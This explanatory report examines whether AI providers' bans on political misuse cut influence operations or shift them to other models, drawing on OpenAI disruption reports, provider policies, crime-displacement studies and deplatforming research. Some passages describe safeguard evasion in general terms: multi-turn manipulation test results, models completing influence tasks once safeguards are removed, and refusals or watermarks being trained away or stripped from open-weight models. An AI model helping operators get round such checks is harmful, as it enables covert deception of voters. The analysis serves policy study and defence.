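# Do AI Providers' Usage Restrictions Reduce Political Misuse or Move It Elsewhere?

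## What it means for misuse to fall or to move

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid people to use them for election interference and covert political influence. They train their models to refuse such requests, and they close the accounts of users who persist. In mid-October 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to help a user plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on that campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

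Whether the refusal achieved anything depends on what the campaign would have looked like with ChatGPT's help. It might have been larger or better written, or exactly the same. Similarly, a restriction reduces political misuse of AI by the difference between how much there would be across all providers without it and how much there is with it. Counting misuse at only one company misses whatever happens at the others. Comparing this year with last year can also mislead, because models get cheaper and better, and elections come and go. If misuse would have doubled over a year without the restriction but grew by half with it, the restriction worked even though total misuse rose.

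In this report, an AI provider is a company that runs a model on its own servers and can therefore refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts. A usage restriction is the provider's published usage policy together with the refusals, automated detection, account bans and blocks on whole countries that enforce it. Enforcement depends on the provider's control of the servers. That control is lost with an open-weight model, because its maker publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download them, run the model privately and alter it.

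Political misuse means using AI to interfere in elections, influence people covertly, or deceive or suppress voters. Much of the documented misuse belongs to influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. The people who run these operations are called operators. Displacement occurs when misuse blocked in one place reappears elsewhere, with another tool or in another form. People had the same worry about deplatforming, in which a social media platform or infrastructure company removes a person, a community or a whole site, and about police work long before that.

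### Who meets the restriction

The people a restriction stops have little in common, and there is no reason to expect them to react alike.

State operators are paid and work under orders, and a refusal by one chatbot does not change those orders. The user who asked about Takaichi had links to Chinese law enforcement, and the reports this person brought to ChatGPT described 300 operators working in a single province. The reports also mentioned experiments with open-weight Chinese models, which OpenAI could not confirm.

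Commercial influence firms work for money. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company, with the same accounts producing pro-Russian material for African audiences and advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. Another user, connected to the Russian network Rybar, had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients, and the user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. A restriction raises such a firm's costs, and a large enough increase might make a contract not worth taking, but the client still wants the work done and can look for another supplier.

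Domestic partisans deceive people in their own country's politics out of conviction, often with little money. Lone users may want only a single fake picture of a candidate. There is little public evidence about either group. OpenAI described four covert influence operations in its February 2026 report, none of them run by a domestic party or a lone citizen.

Lawful campaigns should be counted separately. Providers forbid some things that a candidate's staff may legally do, and when the staff stop using a chatbot for them, the provider counts fewer violations even though political misuse hasn't fallen. Campaigns may well be the group most likely to comply, because they are identifiable, have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. A restriction could therefore look most effective among lawful campaigns, where it has the least harm to prevent.

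### Five responses

Someone who is refused or banned can give up, or carry on at lower quality or volume using whatever the model will still do. They can also return under new accounts, switch to another provider or model, or do the work without AI.

Operators often combine these responses, and one operation, Stop News, used three of the five. OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024 and a year later announced that it had banned a new set of accounts from the same operation. The operators had come back, they were making a much smaller share of images than before, and they were asking ChatGPT for video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

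Operators may also find it easier to do without AI than it seems, because AI often does only a small part of the job. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts, but they filled the institute's website largely by copying. Of the 36 articles that investigators sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Other Russian operators, whose accounts OpenAI banned in October, appeared to use the chatbot mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In a case like that, a refusal would deprive the operators of help with their reports but wouldn't stop the campaign.

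A provider cannot tell the five responses apart using only its own numbers. Suppose ten operators each use provider A's model to write ten batches of deceptive posts a month, and provider A detects all 100. It then tightens its restriction and detects 40 the next month.

| What the operators did | Batches provider A detects | Batches it does not see | All batches | Operators still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
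| Six gave up | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| All ten stayed and wrote less | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Six returned under accounts that provider A did not recognize | 40 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Six moved to another provider or an open-weight model | 40 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Six wrote by hand, at half the speed | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 |

Provider A can truthfully announce a fall of 60 percent in every row, although the total fell by 60 percent, by 30 percent or not at all, depending on the row. The total for that month is the same whether operators give up or write less, but ten operators who are still at work can expand again more easily than four when a better tool comes along. The tally also favors provider A by assuming that it caught all the misuse at the start. Real counts rise and fall with detection effort, so a company that hires more investigators can report more misuse in a year when there was less.

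Moving to another model is common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly banning actors who appeared to use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, told reporters that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of how such actors use any one model. OpenAI was lucky to see more in the Takaichi case. The user came back after the company had refused to help, which is how it learned that the campaign had gone ahead. Had the user taken the status report to a model running on an office computer, OpenAI's records would have shown only the refusal, and the case would have looked like a success.

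### What crime researchers found

Criminologists have argued over the same problem for decades. When police crack down on drug dealing at a street corner, does it stop or move elsewhere? *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for police officers, lists five ways offenders can respond. They can switch to another time, place, target, method or type of offense. Leaving ChatGPT for another model is closest to a change of method, which Guerette calls tactical displacement, because the operator and the intended audience stay the same while the tool changes.

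Crime or misuse can fall overall even when some of it moves elsewhere. In Guerette's example, a neighborhood has 100 fewer crimes after a police project and the area next to it has 50 more, for a net drop of 50. Guerette calls displacement benign if the crime that moves does less harm than before, and malign if the move makes matters worse. Both could happen with AI. An operator who goes back to writing clumsy posts by hand is probably less of a problem than before, but one who learns to run an open-weight model at home may be a bigger problem, even at the same volume of misuse, because no company can then notice or refuse the next request.

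The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which there are also fewer crimes committed in places, or in ways, that the police did not target. Some offenders overestimate how far the new risk extends, and others decide the remaining opportunities are not worth the effort. The equivalent for AI would be an operator who loses an account with one provider, assumes all the others are watching too, and stays away from them.

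*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. The evaluators checked for side effects 572 times and observed displacement in 26 percent of these checks and diffusion in 27 percent. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved to another place with the reduction in the target area, and on average the reduction was larger.

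Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covered 44 studies, found no significant increase in nearby crime, and judged diffusion of benefits more likely than displacement. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small, high-crime areas and came to a similar view, though it mentioned a recent study that found modest displacement. For larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) found that displacement was uncommon, and its pooled analysis showed neither significant displacement nor significant diffusion.

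*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, reports much higher rates. It covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55 percent) found signs of it, and 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion found it. Much of the gap probably comes from what each review counted. Guerette and Bowers counted examinations, which averaged between five and six per study, while CREST counted studies with at least one positive result. If a study made five examinations and found displacement in one, Guerette and Bowers would count one positive result out of five, while CREST would count the whole study as positive. CREST also cautions that many of the studies have designs too weak to show that the intervention caused the change.

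None of these reviews supports the belief that all blocked crime moves elsewhere. They are much less useful for predicting what a banned operator will do, and Guerette's breakdown of the Guerette and Bowers results in the police guide shows why.

| What could change | Examinations | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
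| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the examinations that looked at places. In the other 300, displacement appeared in 84, or 28 percent, and diffusion in 52, or 17 percent. The reassuring overall balance therefore comes from geography, which has no equivalent among AI providers. A burglar who leaves a familiar district has to learn new streets, and a drug dealer may run into a rival's territory, but a chatbot user can open another chatbot in a new browser tab and give it the same instructions. The figures for changes of method rest on only 49 examinations, so they are weak evidence for any particular rate, but they give no reason to expect that restrictions at one provider will usually make the others safer.

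Displacement also depends on the offender. Guerette writes that strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and other opportunities nearby make it likely. Career criminals and people who offend for money tend to move, while opportunists tend to stop. A casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. After street closings and intensive policing at a London prostitution market, many of the women gave up the trade altogether because they had taken it up only for easy money. By this reasoning, the lone user who wanted one fake picture is the most likely to give up, and the state office and the influence firm are the most likely to move. Guerette warns, however, that much of this theory remains untested.

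Even if a firm stops, someone else may take over its work. CREST reports that after security tightened at the port of Rotterdam, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by passing on information or access cards. CREST classes this as a form of displacement. Guerette prefers to call the arrival of new offenders "replacement" and to keep "displacement" for what the original offenders do next. The label makes no difference to the total amount of political misuse, because a client who loses one influence firm to a ban and hires another still has the same campaign.

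The crime figures may also understate displacement. Offenders sometimes move to a jurisdiction that shares no data, or to an offense that victims seldom report, and Guerette points out that researchers then find no displacement because they cannot detect it. Street crime usually has at least a victim or a neighbor who might call the police, but an operator who runs a downloaded open-weight model on a private machine leaves no trace with any AI provider. The only evidence may be the posts themselves, if anyone recognizes them as misuse.

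## What AI providers forbid in politics and how they enforce it

The large AI providers all forbid deception in their published rules, so none allows a covert operator to request fifty posts praising a politician. They disagree about whether an honest candidate for city council may make the same request. This disagreement matters for displacement because a user who switches providers may be escaping a rule that the second provider never had.

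### The rules in late 2026

Among the large chatbot companies, OpenAI restricts campaigns the most. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The clause is worded the same in *Usage policies* (2025).

OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. A campaign may ask ChatGPT to summarize polls, plan events, write internal staff memos or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not ask for campaign emails, text messages, robocalls or social media posts, use the model to decide which voter should get which message, or offer the public a chatbot. Messages tailored to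 particular groups of voters are forbidden even if a staff member reads each one before it is sent. The restrictions apply to all users, including volunteers with no official role. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", so it is unclear whether a volunteer's single Facebook post would be covered.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, allows most of what OpenAI forbids here. The current version of its *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy has no general ban on campaign material. It forbids deception through fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsors, false information about candidates or voting, and mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. It also forbids planting misleading websites for search engines and AI systems to draw on. Another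 clause covers anyone who builds or sells tools for deceptive campaigns, which would include the commercial influence firms in OpenAI's reports.

Anthropic used to be stricter than OpenAI is now. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from using its products for targeted election campaigns, political advocacy or lobbying. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) extended the ban on targeted campaigns to "anyone" and ruled out chatbots that pretend to be a candidate. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred all users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", which, read literally, would have covered a letter to a local newspaper supporting a bike lane.

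Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) ended the blanket ban, effective September 15, 2025, but kept the prohibitions on deception, voter targeting and disrupting democratic processes. The November 2026 policy no longer names voter targeting, so a campaign that picks honest messages to suit voters' profiles does not clearly break it if the campaign follows the separate rules on personal data.

Changes like these can distort a provider's own figures. Writing an honest political leaflet with Claude stopped being a violation on September 15, 2025, so Anthropic's count of political violations could fall from that date even if users' behavior didn't change.

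The other providers never went as far as OpenAI. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on campaigning. When the purpose is to deceive, Google forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, impersonation, and passing off AI output as human work. Google announced the revision in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* and described it as simpler wording with no new rules and no change in enforcement.

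SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok chatbot. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since August, doesn't mention elections but prohibits deceptive impersonation, fabricated endorsements and fake accounts. xAI's much shorter *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) included none of these three bans, but told users in general terms not to mislead people about where AI output came from.

The French company Mistral AI takes a similar approach. Its *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids deliberately misleading content, including falsehoods that undermine "the integrity of a civic or political process". The general ban on misleading content was still in the version ConductAtlas captured in September 2026. Image generators can be stricter. According to ConductAtlas, Midjourney tells users not to make images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election.

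The table below shows how the chatbot companies' rules apply to five tasks. "No specific rule" means that none of the three companies in the last column has a clause specifically about the task, although their general rules on privacy and legality still apply.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, SpaceXSI, Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for the candidate to deliver | Allows | Allows | No specific rule |
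| Write honest campaign emails to 10,000 supporters | Forbids | Allows | No specific rule |
| Decide which voters get which honest message | Forbids | No longer names it | No specific rule |
| Run a campaign chatbot, labeled as AI, for voters | Forbids | Allows | No specific rule |
| Write posts in the names of invented citizens | Forbids | Forbids | Forbid |

Only the last task is political misuse in the sense used here, and it is the only one on which the companies agree. These large providers all forbid it, so a covert operator can gain by switching among them only if one enforces its rules less well than another.

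The public rules do not bind every customer. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI can grant selected partners exceptions to some of its prohibitions.

### From refusal to account ban

Enforcement begins with the model, which the provider trains to refuse certain requests. This works best when the request makes its purpose clear, as when an operator asks for fifty posts from made-up voters in Ohio. If the same operator asks for one post about potholes in the voice of a tired commuter, the request looks like many harmless ones, and nothing in it shows that the post will appear under a stolen photograph. Unlike the other safeguards, trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, so it is still there when a company publishes them, although anyone who downloads the parameters can remove it with further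 training.

Another enforcement tool is the classifier, a separate program that scans conversations for signs of a violation. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for possible misuse, and it has filters that can block an answer in real time. It cautions that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Meta issued terms in July 2026 that require developers who use the models on its servers to let it keep prompts and answers as needed to detect violations, according to the version history at ConductAtlas.

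A provider can scan only what passes through its own systems. Mistral AI states that its usage policy does not apply to its open-source models, or to products running on the infrastructure of a customer or partner. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its downloadable Llama 3 model forbids users to create disinformation, fake online engagement or spam, or to present the model's output as human-made. Meta cannot see what users do on their own computers, so it relies on people to notice violations and report them by email. Some of the best-known Chinese open-weight models have no such rules. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license in January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 license a few months later. Both are standard software licenses that do not restrict what the models are used for.

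Human investigators can connect requests that look harmless individually. A classifier might allow a request for a commuter's post about potholes, while an investigator notices that the same account has requested posts from forty such commuters in three languages. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team for coordinated abuse, and OpenAI's investigators have published regular reports since February 2024. Their investigations still have to start from activity on their own company's servers. Once the text leaves the chat window, the provider doesn't see whether one real supporter or 300 fake accounts post it unless investigators look for it on social media.

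Penalties usually escalate. In early 2024, Anthropic warned users first, suspended them only in extreme cases, and had people review suspensions carefully to avoid punishing innocent users. It can now also slow down or limit an account before closing it. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their whole Google account if they repeat them. Google and OpenAI both accept appeals.

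At least under Anthropic's rules, a ban applies to the person as well as the account. Banned users may not open a new account or use someone else's, and other customers may not give them access. Anthropic can enforce this only if it recognizes them, and an operator who returns with a new name, payment card and habits looks like a new customer.

Some providers also close their services to whole countries. Anthropic forbids users to get around its list of supported regions, and SpaceXSI forbids customers to offer Grok where the company does not. These blocks rely on the apparent location of an account or connection. They are weakest against resellers, which send many people's requests through their own account and so hide who is asking and from where. Even with legitimate apps, the provider may have to rely on the developer to check location. Meta's terms make developers responsible for determining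 where their users are.

The companies have tightened their rules on resellers. Anthropic prohibits unauthorized resale and proxy services. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead, according to the changelog of its usage policies. Since November 2026, it has again required prior approval, but only for services that give other people direct access to its models.

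### Marking and altering images

OpenAI takes extra measures with images because people can mistake an invented scene for evidence. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now responds with cartoon-like illustrations when users request images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. A request for a photograph of ballots in a dumpster, for example, should produce a drawing. OpenAI chose this over outright refusal so that users could still make illustrations and social commentary. A drawing can still mislead, for instance by giving the wrong date for an election, and the company's ban on interference also applies to cartoons.

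OpenAI also adds two marks to the images its models generate. The first is a record of the image's origin, attached to the file under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A cryptographic signature lets software check whether anyone has tampered with the record. A screenshot does not include the record, which is separate from the picture itself. The second mark, SynthID, is an invisible watermark in the picture that can survive screenshots and other changes but carries less information. OpenAI is previewing a public website where people can check an image for either mark.

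A positive result is good evidence that an image came from OpenAI's tools. A negative result is very weak evidence of where the image came from, since the source may be a camera, another company's generator, or OpenAI's tools with the marks damaged. SpaceXSI forbids its users to strip watermarks and origin records, but a deceptive operator has already decided to break the rules. With an open-weight image generator, the operator can switch off any marking. OpenAI announced these marks for images, and they don't help identify posts or articles that ChatGPT writes.

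The marks also depend on other companies. Most people come across AI content on social media and messaging apps, as OpenAI notes, and few will upload a suspicious picture to a checking site. The platform therefore has to read the mark and either show a label or use the mark in deciding what to recommend. Meta (2026) requires advertisers to disclose AI use in certain political ads, and in June it announced that it would add information to ads it detects as made with other companies' AI tools. An unmarked image made on a private computer is harder for such a system to detect. Researchers can also use the marks that survive to trace which provider's images are in circulation.

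### What the tests measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed test results. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes 600 prompts that the company wrote based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. A model passed a prompt by declining the harmful request or helping with the legitimate one. Testing both is sensible because a model that refused everything would score only 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or all but one of the 600 prompts.

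The scores measure how well the models follow Anthropic's policy, which has changed. The June 2024 rules prohibited writing campaign content, so a model trained to follow them would have failed many of the prompts that now count as legitimate. OpenAI's models could also score badly by following OpenAI's rules. A score of 100 percent therefore doesn't show that one provider is safer than another.

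Anthropic also ran a harder test, simulating longer conversations in which the user worked toward an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. An operator who fails can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would get past Opus 4.7 at least once 46 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 65 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and, as Anthropic points out, the public versions also run with extra monitoring and instructions. But they show why a provider needs investigators even when its model refuses most requests.

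In a third, new test, Anthropic checked whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without a human prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to test the models' capabilities, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

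The gap between those two results matters more than the refusals for judging whether restrictions move misuse elsewhere, because it gives some idea of what an operator would gain by finding an equally capable model that doesn't refuse.

Outside organizations have also tested chatbots, with less favorable results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Mistral's chatbot Le Chat in April 2026. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted*, reports that Le Chat repeated falsehoods in half of its answers to prompts about state-sponsored claims on the Iran war. Mistral forbids its users to generate deliberately misleading content, so the audit shows that written rules are a poor guide to how a model behaves. This 50 percent is not comparable to Anthropic's 94 percent, because NewsGuard checked whether a chatbot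 repeats known falsehoods, which can happen because it is badly informed, while Anthropic checked whether its models would help someone trying to manipulate the public.

The audit also covered only the public chatbot. The French Ministry of Armed Forces, another Mistral customer, said it uses a completely different, customized tool. A developer's technology can behave differently across products, and auditors can usually test only the public version.

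All of these tests measure leakage, the share of bad requests that get through at one provider. They don't capture displacement, because the manipulators in Anthropic's simulations could not switch from Claude to another chatbot. Even a perfect score would not show whether real operators stop or go elsewhere after a refusal.

### The burden on lawful campaigns

When Anthropic narrowed its ban, it acknowledged users' complaints that the blanket approach got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The company had originally thought a broad ban appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. In 2025 it still regarded the risks to those processes as prominent, but decided it could address them by prohibiting deception and targeting.

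The same complaint applies to OpenAI's current rule, and candidates with small campaigns have the most reason to make it. A Senate campaign that cannot use ChatGPT for its emails has staff to write them or money to hire a consultant, while a school board candidate who campaigns after work may have neither.

OpenAI replies that campaigns spend much of their time on research, planning, compliance and administration, and that AI can take over some of this work, leaving people more time to meet voters. This helps the school board candidate somewhat, especially since ChatGPT may also draft speeches. It does not help with leaflets and emails, which may be the only way such a candidate can reach most voters. OpenAI also argues that the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary rule, but OpenAI has set no date or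 condition for ending the limits.

A broad ban is also easier to enforce. To apply OpenAI's rule, a reviewer needs to see only that somebody is mass-producing messages for a candidate. To apply Anthropic's, the reviewer may need to know whether the people in the messages exist and who is paying for them, and the conversation may reveal neither. Allowing honest campaigning also gives covert operators a better cover story, since they can pose as campaign consultants and ask for material that Anthropic would let real consultants have. A provider has to weigh that risk against the burden a broad ban puts on honest users.

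OpenAI's ban does less to burden campaigns or benefit the public when campaigns can use another provider. A campaign that wants 10,000 honest emails can have Claude write them the same afternoon without breaking Anthropic's rules. Switching takes the campaign little more time than opening another account, and the public gets hardly any extra time to adapt because the same AI-written emails arrive anyway.

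## What social media bans did to audiences

Someone banned from a social media platform can open an account elsewhere as quickly as a campaign can switch AI providers, but their followers stay on the old platform.

To follow a banned person to a new site, each follower has to notice that the person is gone, find the site, join it, and keep visiting. If half of those remaining make it through each step, about 6 in 100 are left after all four. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a banned person could lose most of their audience even if no follower's opinion changed.

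The ban also stops the banned account from reaching strangers. Large platforms show people posts from accounts they don't follow when a friend shares them or an algorithm recommends them. Someone who has never heard of a particular conspiracy theorist won't look for that person on a smaller site. Thomas and Wahedi (2023) argue in *Disrupting hate* that a hate organization's most dedicated members may seek it out after a platform removes it, while the people it hoped to recruit can lose touch with it completely.

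Unlike a ban, a public correction leaves an account connected to its followers. Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) tracked the accounts behind 3,516 corrected posts and found no meaningful loss of followers.

### Three influencers on Twitter

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) studied three men whom Twitter banned between 2016 and 2018. Alex Jones, a radio host known for conspiracy theories, had about 899,000 followers. Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right British commentator, had 338,000, and Owen Benjamin, a comedian who promoted antisemitic conspiracy theories, had 123,000. The researchers collected more than 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban, including tweets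 by about 9,000 supporters.

The first analysis used an interrupted time series, which compares the number of tweets about each man after his ban with the trend before it. The number fell by 92 percent on average. The number of people tweeting about him for the first time fell by 90 percent, which suggests that the men had largely stopped reaching new people on Twitter.

Some of this drop has little to do with lost fans. Tweets about the men surged just before the bans, partly because opponents were calling on Twitter to act, and those calls stopped once it did. Users also had no account left to address, and tweets that mentioned Jones's account fell from 520 a day to 3. The researchers therefore also compared the men with similar accounts that Twitter had not banned, such as the Drudge Report for Jones. In that comparison, the drops were smaller but still large.

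| Change after the ban | Jones | Yiannopoulos | Benjamin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about him, compared with his earlier trend | −87% | −90% | −98% |
| Tweets about him, compared with a similar account | −64% | −81% | −79% |
| Tweets by his supporters on any subject (median) | −9.3% | −10.0% | −18.5% |
| Severe toxicity of his supporters' tweets (median) | −1.2% | −12.5% | −3.8% |

The toxicity scores come from Google's Perspective software, which estimates how likely a comment is to strike people as rude or disrespectful and drive them out of a discussion. The supporters changed much less than the conversation about the person they supported, and most of them showed no significant change in toxicity.

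Jones's supporters also reacted in opposite ways, which the medians don't show. Of the 2,935 in the sample, 1,234 tweeted significantly less after the ban and 934 tweeted significantly more. Those who became more active were nearly a third of the sample, though Jhaver and colleagues describe them as a small set. The sample also excludes anyone Twitter had banned by the time the researchers collected the data. If the angriest supporters were among those banned, the remaining group would look calmer than the original.

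Bans had mixed effects on the ideas these men promoted. Tweets with the hashtag #pizzagate, which refers to a false story about a child abuse ring, fell by an estimated 48 percent after Jones was banned. Tweets with #qanon8chan rose by an estimated 90 percent relative to their trend, which was downward over the whole year, even though their daily average fell from 159 to 58. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the researchers have the trend right, so a comparison group would be useful.

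### Comparing people banned at different times

In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers by Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube between 2016 and 2021. They measured attention using Google searches and Wikipedia page views, because people can look up a name wherever they came across it. Tweets can't show whether an influencer found an audience elsewhere.

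Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. People who were never banned may be too different from banned influencers to serve as the untreated group, so the researchers used influencers who were banned later.

Suppose a platform bans influencer A in January and influencer B two years later. The table shows how many people view their Wikipedia pages each day, before A's ban and a year after it.

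| | Before A's ban | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, banned in January | 1,000 | 400 | −60% |
| B, not yet banned | 500 | 400 | −20% |
| A without a ban (estimate) | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |

A's page went from 1,000 views a day to 400 after the ban, a loss of 60 percent, but the ban didn't necessarily cause all of it. B lost 20 percent without a ban, perhaps because an election was over and people had lost interest in politics. If A would also have lost 20 percent without a ban, its page would have had 800 views a day. It had 400, so the estimated effect of the ban is a loss of 50 percent.

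This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that A and B would have changed by the same percentage if the platform had banned neither. If A was already going out of fashion and would have dropped to 500 views anyway, the ban reduced its views by only 20 percent. Nobody can observe how A would have changed without the ban. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together beforehand, and if they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven.

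In the real data, attention to the groups moved together until the month before the ban, when it rose sharply for the influencers who were about to lose their accounts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the events that provoked the bans. To keep the spike from distorting the results, they measured changes from three months before each ban.

Attention rose again in the month of the ban and then kept falling. After 12 months, it was an estimated 63 percent lower on Google and 43 percent lower on Wikipedia than it would have been without the ban. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 46 to 75 percent for Google and 24 to 57 percent for Wikipedia. Even at the low end of the Wikipedia interval, the influencer would have lost about a quarter of the attention. The two measures aren't fully independent because many people reach Wikipedia through Google.

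The researchers regard their estimates as a lower bound on the true effect. They reason that a scandal that leads to a ban usually makes people more curious about the person, so the ban would have reduced attention even more without the scandal. This is plausible for the first weeks but less certain a year later, because a person can also lose allies, jobs and invitations over a scandal. Some of the lost attention may therefore be due to the behavior that led to the ban.

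The effect was significantly larger for the third of influencers who had received the most attention a year before their bans. Their Wikipedia pages had averaged about 13,000 views a day, compared with 100 for the rest. The effect was also larger for people banned for misinformation or manipulation, though there were only 23 such bans. It is unclear why well-known people lose more attention, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that bans mainly reduce attention from people who come across an influencer by chance. Well-known influencers probably have more of these people in their audience.

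### The followers who stayed on the platform

Thomas and Wahedi could see what individual followers read because they worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta. In each of six operations, Facebook removed several hundred core members of hate organizations. The researchers tracked 26,359 users who had recently seen or responded to these members' posts. The timing of each operation depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, so users whose organization was still on Facebook were a reasonable comparison group.

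The users viewed an average of 4.9 hateful posts and comments a day before a removal and almost 0.5 fewer afterwards, a drop of about a tenth. The drop remained when the researchers excluded anything the removed members had written, so the users were also viewing less hateful material from other people.

People who had paid little attention to the organization immediately saw and wrote less hate speech. Its closest followers saw and wrote more at first, but within two months they too were below their earlier level. A study that ended after a few weeks would have made the increase among close followers look lasting.

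Thomas and Wahedi take the early backlash as a sign that the organization's closest followers had no other platform ready. They argue that people who could easily have followed it elsewhere would have become less active on Facebook immediately. But people can complain on Facebook and join the organization's new channel the same evening, and Facebook's data would include only the complaints. Outside researchers can't examine the individual records because Meta does not share them.

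Twitter carried out a much larger removal on January 8, 2021, two days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, suspending President Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a paper in *Nature* for which McCabe and colleagues analyzed the posts of more than 500,000 users. The share of tweets linking to misinformation dropped sharply. The suspended accounts had stopped posting, and their followers no longer had those posts to share. Some of the remaining users who regularly spread false claims, including followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, also chose to leave Twitter.

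McCabe and colleagues could not reliably say how much of the drop the suspensions caused. The riot and the heavy news coverage of it happened in the same week and could have changed what people shared even if Twitter had done nothing. The drop is less likely to have been a normal end to an election season, because misinformation stayed high after the 2020 election until January 6, whereas it had declined right after Trump won in 2016.

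Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a political survey in late 2020, and estimated each person's politics from the news sites they linked to. After the suspensions, the remaining users' links became more extreme, by roughly the difference between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, then moved back toward the center over the following year. Similar users on Reddit became less extreme immediately, with no later change in the trend.

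Buntain and Snegovaya used an interrupted time series, with Reddit as a check on the effect of the news. Difference-in-differences would not have worked well because the suspensions affected all of Twitter, leaving no untreated Twitter users to compare with, and there was no good reason to expect Reddit users to follow a parallel trend. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts had disappeared or gone quiet, and conservatives were more likely to be among them. It is therefore unclear how much of the later shift toward moderation came from people changing what they shared and how much from people leaving.

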